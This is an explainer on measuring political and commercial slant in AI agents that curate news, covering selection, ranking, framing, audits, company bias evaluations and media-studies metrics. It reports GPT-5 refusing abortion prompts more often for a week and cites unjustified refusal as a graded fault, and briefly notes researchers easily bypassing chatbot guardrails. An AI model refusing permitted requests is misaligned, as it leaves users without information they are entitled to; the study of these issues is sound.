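# Measuring editorial slant in AI agents that curate content over time

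## What an AI curator decides

An AI curator is an artificial intelligence system that decides which items people see, in what order, and sometimes in what words. The items may be news stories, posts on a social network or products in a shop. Some AI curators only rank posts for a feed and leave the wording alone. Others are agents, which do the job repeatedly, use tools such as web search, and often keep a memory of earlier sessions. Most agents that handle news run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to read and write prose from very large collections of text.

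Newspaper editors make the same kinds of decisions as AI curators, but all their readers get the same edition, and a critic can buy a copy. An AI curator can make a different edition for each person every morning, and usually nobody else sees it. If those editions favor one party or one company's products, the slant may be too small to notice in any single edition but still add up to a large one over a year.

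### From a question to a briefing

*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when a person asks an agent, "What's in the news today?" The agent queries the open web, retrieves and ranks sources, and writes an answer from what it retrieved. To see where the agent makes editorial choices, suppose that dockworkers have gone on strike at a large port.

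The agent first writes search queries. "Port strike economic damage" and "dockworkers pay dispute" are both reasonable queries, but they return different articles. The returned articles form the candidate pool, meaning all the items available when the agent chooses. If no query found the union's statement, the agent cannot pick it unless it searches again.

Next, the agent selects which articles to keep, say five out of forty. It has a lot of freedom in this step. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave language models pools of 100 social media posts and asked for the top ten from each. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten posts out of 100, ignoring order. The models saw only the text of the posts, without authors' names or like counts, so any preference had to come from what the models had learned in training and from the wording of the request.

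The curator decides the order of the stories, such as whether the strike leads the briefing or comes fourth, after the football. Position matters because readers' attention runs out. Minici and colleagues examined only the top ten results in their audit, reasoning that most people online go no further.

The agent then summarizes the stories, and its wording frames them. "Dockworkers walk out over pay" and "Strike threatens Christmas deliveries" could head two accurate summaries of the same article. A summary also leaves out some facts, which might include the union's figure for lost wages or the port's figure for lost trade. Finally, the agent cites its sources, which directs readers to some outlets and not others.

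An agent can omit material when it searches, when it selects from the results or when it summarizes them, and the finished briefing doesn't show the omission. A researcher who has only the briefing cannot tell whether the agent passed over a union's statement or never found it. With the candidate pool, the researcher can compare what the agent picked with what it could have picked. But the agent's own queries produced that pool, so a lopsided query followed by a fair selection would show no slant in this comparison.

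An ordinary social media feed involves fewer steps. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists four: the system gathers an inventory of public content, considers signals such as a person's past engagement, predicts what that person will find relevant, and ranks the results. None of these steps rewrites a post, so slant can enter through selection and ordering but not through rewording.

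### What counts as slant

Slant is a consistent departure from a stated baseline in favour of one political side or commercial interest, whether or not anyone intended it. The baseline is the mix of content against which a researcher compares the curator's output, and the verdict can depend on which mix the researcher picks. With the candidate pool as baseline the arithmetic is short. Pagan and colleagues subtract shares:

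Δp = p(recommended) − p(pool)

If left-leaning authors wrote 30% of the posts in the pool and 36% of the posts the model recommended, the departure is six percentage points. A departure of that size in one briefing may be chance, so the definition requires departures to be "consistent", meaning that they go in the same direction over many briefings.

Factual error is a separate and common fault. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a BBC test from early 2025 in which four AI assistants introduced factual errors in 19% of their answers to questions about the BBC's news content. In an analysis by the ratings company NewsGuard later that year, ten leading models affirmed false news claims 35% of the time. Errors produce slant if they mostly help one side, but a curator that misreports both sides equally is unreliable without being slanted.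 A curator could also be slanted without making any factual errors, for example by leaving out every story that embarrassed one party.

Slant also differs from stated opinion, which researchers measure by giving models political questionnaires. An agent that declines to say who is right about the strike must still decide whether to lead with it, and a model whose questionnaire answers fall left of centre might pick articles quite evenly. Researchers would have to test whether stated opinion and slant are correlated.

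Personalisation is harder to separate from slant. Two people get different briefings because they have asked for or clicked on different things, and that alone is not slant. Suppose the baseline is an even split between left-leaning and right-leaning items, but a left-leaning reader gets 70% left-leaning items and a right-leaning reader gets 40%. The average is 55%. Each reader is 15 points from that average, which reflects personalisation. The average is five points from the baseline, which looks like slant only if we assume the two readers' tastes are equally strong. If the right-leaning reader reads more widely, the five points may result from that reader's own choices.

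### What time adds

The most obvious effect of time is that a small slant is repeated. A briefing of ten items a day contains 3,650 items in a year. If one item in twenty goes to a side that would not otherwise have had it, the reader sees about 180 such items in a year, even though half the daily briefings contain none. A curator's cumulative slant is the slant of everything it has shown over a period, taken together.

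Memory lets an agent's earlier interactions with a user affect what it selects later, whereas repetition alone would leave each day's choice independent of the last. Metaxa and Engler treat the memory feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2024 as a turning point, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and others have since added their own. Such a feature can store a person's job, location and preferences, along with earlier conversations. An agent that noted in March that its user cares about the cost of strikes may look for coverage of that topic in June.

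The audience's response works similarly. People can click only on what they see, so a curator that treats clicks as evidence of taste will find support for its earlier choices. Both are feedback loops, in which a curator's past choices change its later ones through its memory, audience or training data.

Model updates come from outside the loop. Companies announce many changes to their models, but Metaxa and Engler point out that companies may also change a model or its default instructions without telling anyone. Their project, AI Watchman, sends LLMs the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. Its preliminary measurements indicated that in September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, OpenAI's GPT-5 refused abortion-related prompts more often, then returned to its earlier rate a week later. Metaxa and Engler do not claim to have established why.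 Without the weekly record, this apparent change would have gone undetected, because nobody can go back and test the model as it was that week.

The natural unit of study is therefore the run, which is one agent's continuous history from its start to the end of observation. LLM outputs vary partly at random, so two agents with identical instructions may drift apart, and a single run shows only one possible course of events. Even for a single question, Metaxa and Engler's early work suggests repeating the same prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Repeating a year-long run that often would take much more work.

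### Curators in use

In October 2025, as Pagan and colleagues recount, Elon Musk announced that X (formerly Twitter) would leave the ranking of posts entirely to Grok, the family of AI models from his company xAI. By November, Grok was ranking both main feeds, "For You" and "Following". Social Media Today reported that X switched on the new order of the Following feed automatically for everyone with the latest version of the app, but still offered a chronological order. In its published code, X (2026) describes the For You ranker as a Grok-based model that predicts how likely a person is to like, reply to or otherwise act on a post, not as a chatbot that reads each post and weighs its merits.

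X's public explanations are out of date. On its undated help page, X attributes its recommendations to "a variety of signals" and does not mention Grok. X also tells users there that the app reopens on the feed they last had open, but Social Media Today reported that X now defaults to For You regardless.

The system also keeps changing. X introduced Grok-powered timelines on more than 75 topics for paying users in April 2026, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026). Two further changes to the recommendation algorithm were reported on 20 October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents them as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. A study of the feed from summer 2026 would describe a curator that X has since changed.

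Bluesky, a smaller social network built on an open protocol, took a different approach with Attie, a separate app that its former chief executive, Jay Graber, announced in March 2026. Bluesky says that a person describes the sort of posts they want and a coding agent builds the feed. Attie runs on Anthropic's model Claude and was open by invitation only at launch, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026) covers a later research mode, Quests, that analyses trends and communities on the network. Mitchell (2026), in *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites*, reports that Attie can now also make polls, games and small websites. Attie's users have more say than users of a feed that a platform sets for them, but the agent still has to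 interpret their descriptions, for example by deciding whether a post about a strike belongs in a feed of "posts about the economy".

Chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, carry out every step from query to retelling. Google also places AI-written summaries (AI Overviews) above its search results. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) notes that Google disables these for certain queries, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a row of original reports instead. Searches for a story's background can still produce a summary.

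OpenAI added two further forms in autumn 2025. Its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has a side panel that can summarise the page on screen. The reader has already chosen the page, so the AI only decides how to frame it. Its Pulse feature researches overnight, drawing on a person's past chats and feedback, and delivers a briefing in the morning. Nobody types a question for a scheduled briefing, so the agent also chooses the topics.

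### How many people rely on them

Estimates of how many people get news from AI differ widely, mostly because surveys ask about different things. The 2026 *Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Of these, 10% said they used AI chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source of news. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, adds that use is not rising in Britain or the United States. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. The two results are compatible, since a person who asks a chatbot about the news every other month would count in the 46% but usually not in the 10%.

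More people expect to use chatbots for election information than report doing so. Metaxa and Engler cite a February 2026 poll in which 39% of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. In October, shortly before the midterms, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots this way, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people. About half of American adults use chatbots for some purpose, so most users were not asking about the election. Those who did ask mostly wanted information about candidates or issues, but MPR News' *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes some voters asking AI whom to vote for.

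Minici and colleagues estimate from large collections of conversations that between 1.3% and 5% of chatbot queries seek news. They also report that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025. If their range holds for ChatGPT, it received roughly 33 to 125 million news requests a day.

In the Reuters Institute's data, 17% of the youngest group use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use is also above average among people who place themselves very far to the left (16%) or right (15%). When asked what they do with chatbots, 35% of users mentioned getting the latest news, 34% mentioned summaries, and 33% said they ask how reliable a news source is. Across 27 markets, 9% of people use chatbots for news and 4% say they always or often click through to the source, so fewer than half of these users say they regularly open the articles behind the answer.

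## Tests that score one answer at a time

Most tests for political bias in language models score each reply separately. A researcher sends a prompt in a fresh session, and a person or a second model scores the answer. The prompt may be a multiple-choice quiz, an open question, or one of two matched requests from opposite political sides. The same model can look balanced with one type of prompt and biased with another.

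### Questionnaires

The simplest design gives a model a quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, lists propositions to agree or disagree with and converts the answers into positions on an economic and a social axis. Scoring takes no judgment, so anyone can run the quiz on each new model. Researchers can also use statements from a particular country's politics. In February and March 2026, a Danish team tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families, among others, on statements from candidate tests, the quizzes that match Danish voters with politicians. The team concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

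A model's quiz score depends on which propositions the quiz's writers chose. A model scores in the center if its answers to those propositions balance out, but that point may not be the center of any real electorate. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) instead compared ChatGPT with the average American and found that their values diverged.

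Some models also resist taking sides. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots. Most had guardrails against such questions, but the researchers easily bypassed them in all but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. Answers obtained this way may not resemble what an ordinary user would get.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that users rarely make a chatbot pick from a fixed list. He kept three questionnaires, running each ten times per model, and added three measures of open-ended writing:

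- **Vocabulary.** He compared the models' use of two-word phrases with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, using 1,000 phrases typical of each party.
- **Policy advice.** A second model labeled the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- **Sentiment.** The same labeling model rated how positively the models wrote about 290 public figures.

The vocabulary measure comes closest of these to measuring framing, since "estate tax" and "death tax" name the same tax. Rozado checked it on a million articles from 48 news outlets, where it correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' leanings. He cautions that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English, which would make a model that writes ordinary prose look slightly Democratic.

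To combine the four results, Rozado standardized each one and took the average:

z = (model's result − average result) / standard deviation

All the chat models Rozado tested leaned left. Of the 20 he ranked, Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b leaned least and its Gemini 1.5 Flash leaned most. Because the formula subtracts the average of the tested models, the combined score shows how a model compares with the others, not how far it is from neutral. Rozado adds that a different mix of methods might change the ranking.

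### The Washington Post's audit

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported the Washington Post's test of six models. The questions came from a Dartmouth and Stanford study of how readers rate slant, and the published percentages imply there were 30. Each model had to answer in at most 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post asked every question five times and found that the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable.

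OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (from the right-wing network Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%. OpenAI and Google told the Post they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products.

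A replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, supports part of that complaint. Its author got similar results with the Post's prompt, then removed the constraints in steps. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same prompt | similar | 38.0% |
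| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as "fringe" if fewer than 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. One such question was whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, so arguing only against conquest is weak evidence that a model has a left-wing bias.

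The word limit is unusual for a chat, but a news digest often gives a story only a headline and one sentence. If models leave out opposing views first when space is short, a curator writing blurbs may behave more like the models in the Post's test than those in the replication. This is a guess, since neither test had models write blurbs.

The replication also shows that counting sides is a crude measure. Under the most lenient condition, GPT-5.5 gave both sides 81.1% of the time, but stricter scoring found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of the same answers. For Claude, the figures were 100% and 29.5%. One commenter on the post notes that a model would pass the Post's test perfectly if it always presented both sides, even if it always picked the left-wing policy when asked to choose. This case is worrying for a curator because most of its job is choosing.

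Testers disagree even about which way a model leans. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, but in the Post's audit Grok leaned left more often than right. Forum AI also judged the models' choice of sources, which most single-answer tests ignore. But its headline result, which Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes, gives no separate rate for slant, because it is that election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time.

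### The companies' own evaluations

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

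OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. This estimate covers all responses, including those about recipes, homework and code. If one response in twenty touched on politics, the rate among those would be below 0.2%, which is still low.

Anthropic tests for political bias with paired prompts. For example, a tester asks a model for a persuasive essay in favor of one party's health policy, then for one in favor of the other party's. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores low on even-handedness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

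Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the pairs of replies, which is a concern because Claude models were among those tested. Anthropic therefore had GPT-5 regrade a subsample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but never did what the user asked.

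These high scores are compatible with the Post's findings because the two tests measure different things. Paired prompts test whether a model will argue for either side on request, whereas the Post's questions test which side it brings up when nobody has requested one.

Anthropic has since reported better results, but in less detail. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. In October 2026 the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that result. It tested two Claude models on 36 pairs of its own, and an outside judge passed them on 34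 to 36 pairs. That sample is too small to confirm 99%, since a model with a true rate of 92% would pass all 36 about one time in twenty. If most leading models reach 99%, the test will no longer distinguish between them.

### What the tests do well

Single-answer tests are cheap enough for a company to repeat before every release, and a few thousand prompts and a grader model cover hundreds of topics. Giving every model the same prompts makes it possible to compare them, but differences in settings can still affect the results. For example, Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

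Outsiders can also check these tests more easily than they could check a year of personal briefings. The Post published its code, so the LessWrong author could rerun the audit and vary the prompt one sentence at a time. The instruction "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to matter more than the reading level, though the difference was within the margin of error. The word "essay" may have encouraged a one-sided argument.

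### Ten fair items

Suppose a reader asks an agent for ten items about the port strike. The agent returns stories on the port's daily losses, ships waiting at anchor, a supermarket short of fruit, a car plant short of parts, late Christmas toys, an inflation forecast, a farmer's spoiled exports, a poll of annoyed shoppers, layoffs at a trucking firm and the cost of the last strike. Each story is accurate and neutrally worded, but the selection favors the employers because none of the stories mentions pay, injuries or what the union has offered.

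A grader that scores the items one by one would pass all ten. A grader that applies OpenAI's rule about one-sided coverage to the whole briefing might flag it, but only if it has information about what was left out. It has that information for the death penalty, because the standard arguments on each side are common in its training data. The injury report that the union published yesterday is too recent to be in that data, so the grader could not detect its omission unless someone also gave it the candidate pool.

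OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because search involves separate systems for retrieving and selecting sources. This makes sense for a test of how a model writes, but it excludes the steps where a news agent has the most freedom.

The prompts also differ from what people usually ask. In a week's sample of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics or social issues, while about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. On Election Day the political share rose to about 10%, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood. A model can answer such questions without expressing an opinion and still favor one candidate by its choice of facts. Requests for help with a decision were much more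 common for low-profile contests such as judicial races, where voters presumably have less other information to compare with the reply.

These tests also leave out memory and repetition. The Post switched personalization off, and Anthropic notes that its evaluation scores one response to one short prompt. This makes answers easier to compare, but a briefing that leads with the port's losses scores the same whether it is the first to do so or the thirtieth in a row. Repeating the same questions weekly, as AI Watchman does, would not show the effect of a user's history either, unless that history carried over between sessions.

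### Whether answers predict choices

One reasonable argument for single-answer tests is that the same trained model writes the answers and picks the articles, so whatever slanted one in training may also have slanted the other. A test of its answers could then stand in for a more laborious test of its choices.

Rozado has some evidence that slant on the four measures has a shared cause. He included two models that had received extra training on politically skewed text, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, and each leaned in the intended direction on all four. So one change in training can affect quiz answers, vocabulary, policy advice and sentiment together. But base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, came out centrist on the quizzes and mildly left on the other three measures. Rozado suspects noise in the quiz results, because base models often answer quizzes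 incoherently. All four measures concern what a model says rather than which articles it chooses.

There are also reasons to expect a model's answers and selections to differ in slant. Companies train and instruct their models to give balanced answers, which might reduce slant in the answers without changing what the models select. Anthropic says its system prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's replies, but developers who build their own agents on Claude can write different instructions. A written answer also has room for opposing views, whereas an agent compiling a briefing can only include or omit each article. The LessWrong author's working hypothesis is that models lean mildly left and correct for it when they have the space. If so, slant could be stronger in selections than in long answers. Researchers have found differences between the sources models say they prefer and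 those they pick.

A direct test would give many models the same candidate pools, measure how far each model's selections depart from the pool, and check whether its questionnaire or paired-prompt score predicts that departure. The six models in the Post's audit would be too few, because the correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test. With twenty models, the threshold would be about 0.44. The test should also compare scores with selections separately for each topic. In the Post's audit, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights but leaned left on much else, so its overall score would be a poor guide to how it might handle that subject.

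Retraining a single model would be more convincing than comparing models from different companies, which differ in many other ways. Researchers could push a model's answers left or right, as with Rozado's pair, and check whether its article choices shift the same way. They could also train a model until it passes an even-handedness test, as companies do. If its selections stayed as lopsided as before, even a score of 99% on that test would be no reason to trust its briefings.

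## Measures from media studies, and the choice of baseline

Media scholars were measuring slant in newspapers and broadcasts decades before AI curators existed. They score what an outlet publishes over months or years, and a curator's output is more like that than like a reply to a single prompt. Researchers can apply most of these methods to AI briefings, but the methods will have the same faults there. Researchers also have to use their own judgment to decide what mix of stories a fair editor would publish, because none of the methods provides that baseline.

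### Gatekeeping, coverage and statements

*Media Bias in Presidential Elections* (D'Alessio and Allen, 2000) pooled 59 quantitative studies of American campaigns since 1948. It defined gatekeeping bias as a preference for stories from one party, coverage bias as a difference in how much coverage each party gets, and statement bias as a difference in how favorable that coverage is. In an AI curator, gatekeeping bias corresponds to selection and statement bias to framing. Coverage bias could come from picking more stories about one candidate or from writing longer summaries of those stories. The scheme has no separate category for the order of stories.

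The pooled studies showed no significant bias in newspapers and virtually none in newsmagazines. Network television had small coverage and statement biases, which D'Alessio and Allen thought were probably insubstantial. The newspaper result is weak evidence about any single paper, because papers that lean in opposite directions can average out to zero. Researchers who surveyed US political journalists and analyzed newspaper content also found no gatekeeping bias, according to The Conversation's *Claims of ideological bias among the media may be overblown*.

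Gatekeeping is hard to measure because the researcher needs to know which stories the editor could have run. Groseclose and Milyo, in *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), doubted that anyone could list those stories. A newspaper chooses from a huge number of possible stories, and nobody knows what proportion of them should be about, say, corporate fraud. AI curators are easier to study in this respect because a developer can log every item an agent retrieved. The log is a usable list of candidates, though it omits anything the agent's queries missed.

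### Counting think tanks and phrases

Groseclose and Milyo avoided the problem by looking at which experts an outlet cites. They counted how often news stories, excluding editorials, cited each of 200 think tanks and policy groups. They did the same for speeches in Congress from 1993 to 2002. Members of Congress already had scores from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that rates them by their votes, with higher scores for more liberal records. If a newspaper cited one think tank twice as often as another, Groseclose and Milyo would give it the ADA score of a legislator who cited them in the same ratio.

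To handle many groups at once, they modeled the probability that a legislator with score x cites group j:

P(j | x) = exp(a_j + b_j·x) / Σ_k exp(a_k + b_k·x)

The term b_j is larger for groups that liberals prefer to cite, and a_j covers everything else that attracts citations, such as a reputation for careful research. An outlet's score is the x that best fits its own citations. By this measure, 18 of 20 national outlets were left of center.

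An advantage of this method is that nobody has to decide how liberal a think tank is, but the averages can be odd. The American Civil Liberties Union scored 49.8, just to the right of the political center at 50.1, because conservatives repeatedly quoted its opposition to a campaign finance bill. One Republican senator, Mitch McConnell, accounted for more than an eighth of the citations of the group in Congress.

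The more serious fault is the assumption that reporters and politicians cite groups for the same reasons. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, gives several ways it could fail. Reporters may want technical experts, and if more of those work at left-of-center groups, ordinary reporting will look liberal. The conservative Heritage Foundation puts much of its effort into influencing legislators, and if Congress therefore cites it more than the press does, the method counts the difference as liberal bias in the press. The periods also didn't match, since the Wall Street Journal's score came from four months of 2002. The assumption seems even less likely to hold for an AI agent, whose citations depend partly on which organizations' pages its search tool can find and read.

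In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) compared the language of newspapers with that of Congress. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched that year's Congressional Record for phrases that one party used much more than the other. They dropped phrases that newspapers used very rarely or very often, then kept the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases that best separated the parties on a chi-squared test.

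For each phrase p, they fitted a line relating a legislator's use of the phrase to the share of the 2004 vote that George W. Bush had won in the legislator's district or state. The line has an intercept a_p and a slope b_p, and the slope is positive for phrases that legislators from more Republican places use more. If f_pn is the phrase's share of all the partisan phrases in newspaper n, the newspaper's score is:

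ŷ_n = Σ_p b_p·(f_pn − a_p) / Σ_p b_p²

The score estimates how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. Gentzkow and Shapiro computed it for 433 daily papers, whereas Groseclose and Milyo had covered 20 outlets. Rozado's vocabulary test of chatbots uses the same basic idea.

The scores are noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the formula to the legislators themselves, the results correlated at 0.61 with the legislators' known ideology, so only 37% (0.61²) of the variation in scores reflected ideology. If newspaper scores are equally noisy, 63% of the variation among them is noise. Single phrases can also distort a score. The Chicago Defender scored more than 13 standard deviations from the mean, largely because it often printed "African American," a phrase that liberals in Congress use more, and the researchers excluded the newspaper. Their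 list of the most Republican phrases includes "Grand Ole Opry." Scoring AI summaries this way would require many summaries per score and a new list of phrases, since parties change their vocabulary.

Nyhan considers the phrase method a better starting point than think-tank citations. He also compared the two methods' scores for the six outlets that both teams had covered, and found a correlation of 0.36. Removing the Wall Street Journal raised it to 0.94, but removing the Washington Times instead lowered it to −0.90. Six outlets are too few to tell whether the methods measure the same thing.

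### Outlet scores and article scores

Outlet scores are convenient for auditing AI curators because an auditor can look them up. Some are based on audiences, so an outlet gets a right-leaning score if Republicans share or read its articles much more than Democrats do. Others come from experts. At the ratings company Ad Fontes Media, one analyst from the left, one from the center and one from the right rate each article in a weekly sample.

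Audience scores can reflect things other than content. If two outlets with different readers publish the same wire story word for word, an audience-based method can score the two copies differently. Such scores are also hard to use for studying feeds, because a feed that shows an outlet mainly to conservatives will give it a conservative audience, and the outlet's score will then partly measure the feed. Expert scores avoid this, but experts can rate only a limited number of articles, and they disagree with each other.

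An outlet score also gives every article from an outlet the same leaning. In 2019 the New York Times published both Paul Krugman, a left-wing columnist, and Bret Stephens, a right-wing one. An agent that always picked Krugman would get the same score as one that always picked Stephens.

Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, a Tel Aviv University working paper, estimated how much this matters. Two expert raters scored 3,759 articles from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing) without seeing which outlet had published them, considering each article's language, political position and choice of issue. A third person stepped in when the raters disagreed about the direction of the slant. The researchers then trained Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 on 3,033 of these ratings and had it score about a million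 political articles that roughly 100 leading US outlets published in 2019. They masked the outlet's name in the text so that the model could not use it as a clue.

The model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the experts' average ratings on 726 articles held back from training. Because the experts disagreed with one another, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.91. The scores also correlated at 0.83 with Ad Fontes ratings of 512 articles.

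About 70% of the variation in slant was among articles from the same outlet. The researchers computed this share from the human ratings and subtracted an estimate of rater error, which would have inflated it. Much of the strong slant was in opinion pieces, 43% of which scored at least 2 in either direction, compared with 2% of other articles. An agent that picks opinion columns from a mainstream paper could therefore be far more slanted than the paper is on average.

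Braghieri and colleagues then compared the articles that Republicans and Democrats clicked on while using Facebook. The gap in average slant was 53% larger when each article had its own score than when it was given its outlet's average. Outlet scores understated the gap because, even within the same outlet, each party's supporters clicked more on articles that were closer to their own views. Outlet scores can also overstate slant. If an agent took only moderate articles from strongly right-wing outlets, outlet scores would make its briefing look more right-wing than it was.

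Scoring articles with an off-the-shelf model is risky. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labeled neutral articles as left-leaning and identified "Far Left" articles with 19.2% accuracy but "Far Right" ones with only 2.0%. Scoring the curator's list and the candidate pool with the same model removes part of the problem, because placing every article 0.2 points too far left doesn't change the difference between list and pool. But if the model cannot recognize far-right articles, the comparison won't show that a curator has dropped them.

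### The slant of a ranked list

Once each item has a score, the slant of a list is a weighted average minus the baseline:

S = (Σ w_r·s_r) / (Σ w_r) − B, where w_r = 1/log₂(1 + r)

Here s_r is the leaning of the item at rank r, from −1 for left to +1 for right, and B is the average leaning of the baseline on the same scale. The weights w_r give more importance to items near the top. The top item has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the fifth 0.39 and the tenth 0.29.

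Suppose an agent puts five left-leaning items above five right-leaning ones. The list is even by a plain count. The weights of the top five add up to 2.95 and those of all ten to 4.54, so the left-leaning items get 65% of the total weight. Against an even baseline (B = 0), S is (1.60 − 2.95) / 4.54, or about −0.30.

The logarithm is a convention in research on search and recommendation. *Contextual Hybrid Session-based News Recommendation with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), for example, uses a logarithmic discount to measure how varied a list of news articles is. Readers may lose interest faster than this discount implies. With weights of 1/r, the top five items would get 78% of the total weight, and for someone who reads only three items, the list is entirely left-leaning. An auditor who knows how far people scroll should base the weights on that.

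S is an average, so it misses some differences between lists. Ten centrist items score 0, as does a mix of far-left and far-right items whose weights cancel. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) instead compares the whole distribution of a list with that of a reference set, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions match and grows as they differ. This would detect a lack of centrist items, but it has no sign, so it cannot show which side benefited. Reporting it alongside S takes little extra work.

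A single left-right score also fits some subjects badly. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their positions on 20 issues and found that opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to the main liberal-conservative divide. For a briefing on the port strike, "for the union" and "for the employers" might be better labels than left and right.

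### One list, three baselines

Suppose an agent's output over a month is 50% left-leaning, 30% right-leaning and 20% centrist. Ignoring rank for simplicity, we can define its lean as the left share minus the right share, which is 20 points.

| Baseline | Left / right / center | Lean of baseline | How far left of it the agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even pool | 40 / 40 / 20 | 0 points | 20 points |
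| News aggregator | 45 / 30 / 25 | 15 points left | 5 points |
| Pool screened for reliability | 50 / 30 / 20 | 20 points left | 0 points |

The agent's output is the same in every row. Depending on which row they used, one newspaper could report that the agent is heavily biased and another that it is perfectly fair, without either making an arithmetic error. The agent differs from the aggregator (Google News would be a real example) because it carried five points more left-leaning material and five points less from the center, with the same share from the right.

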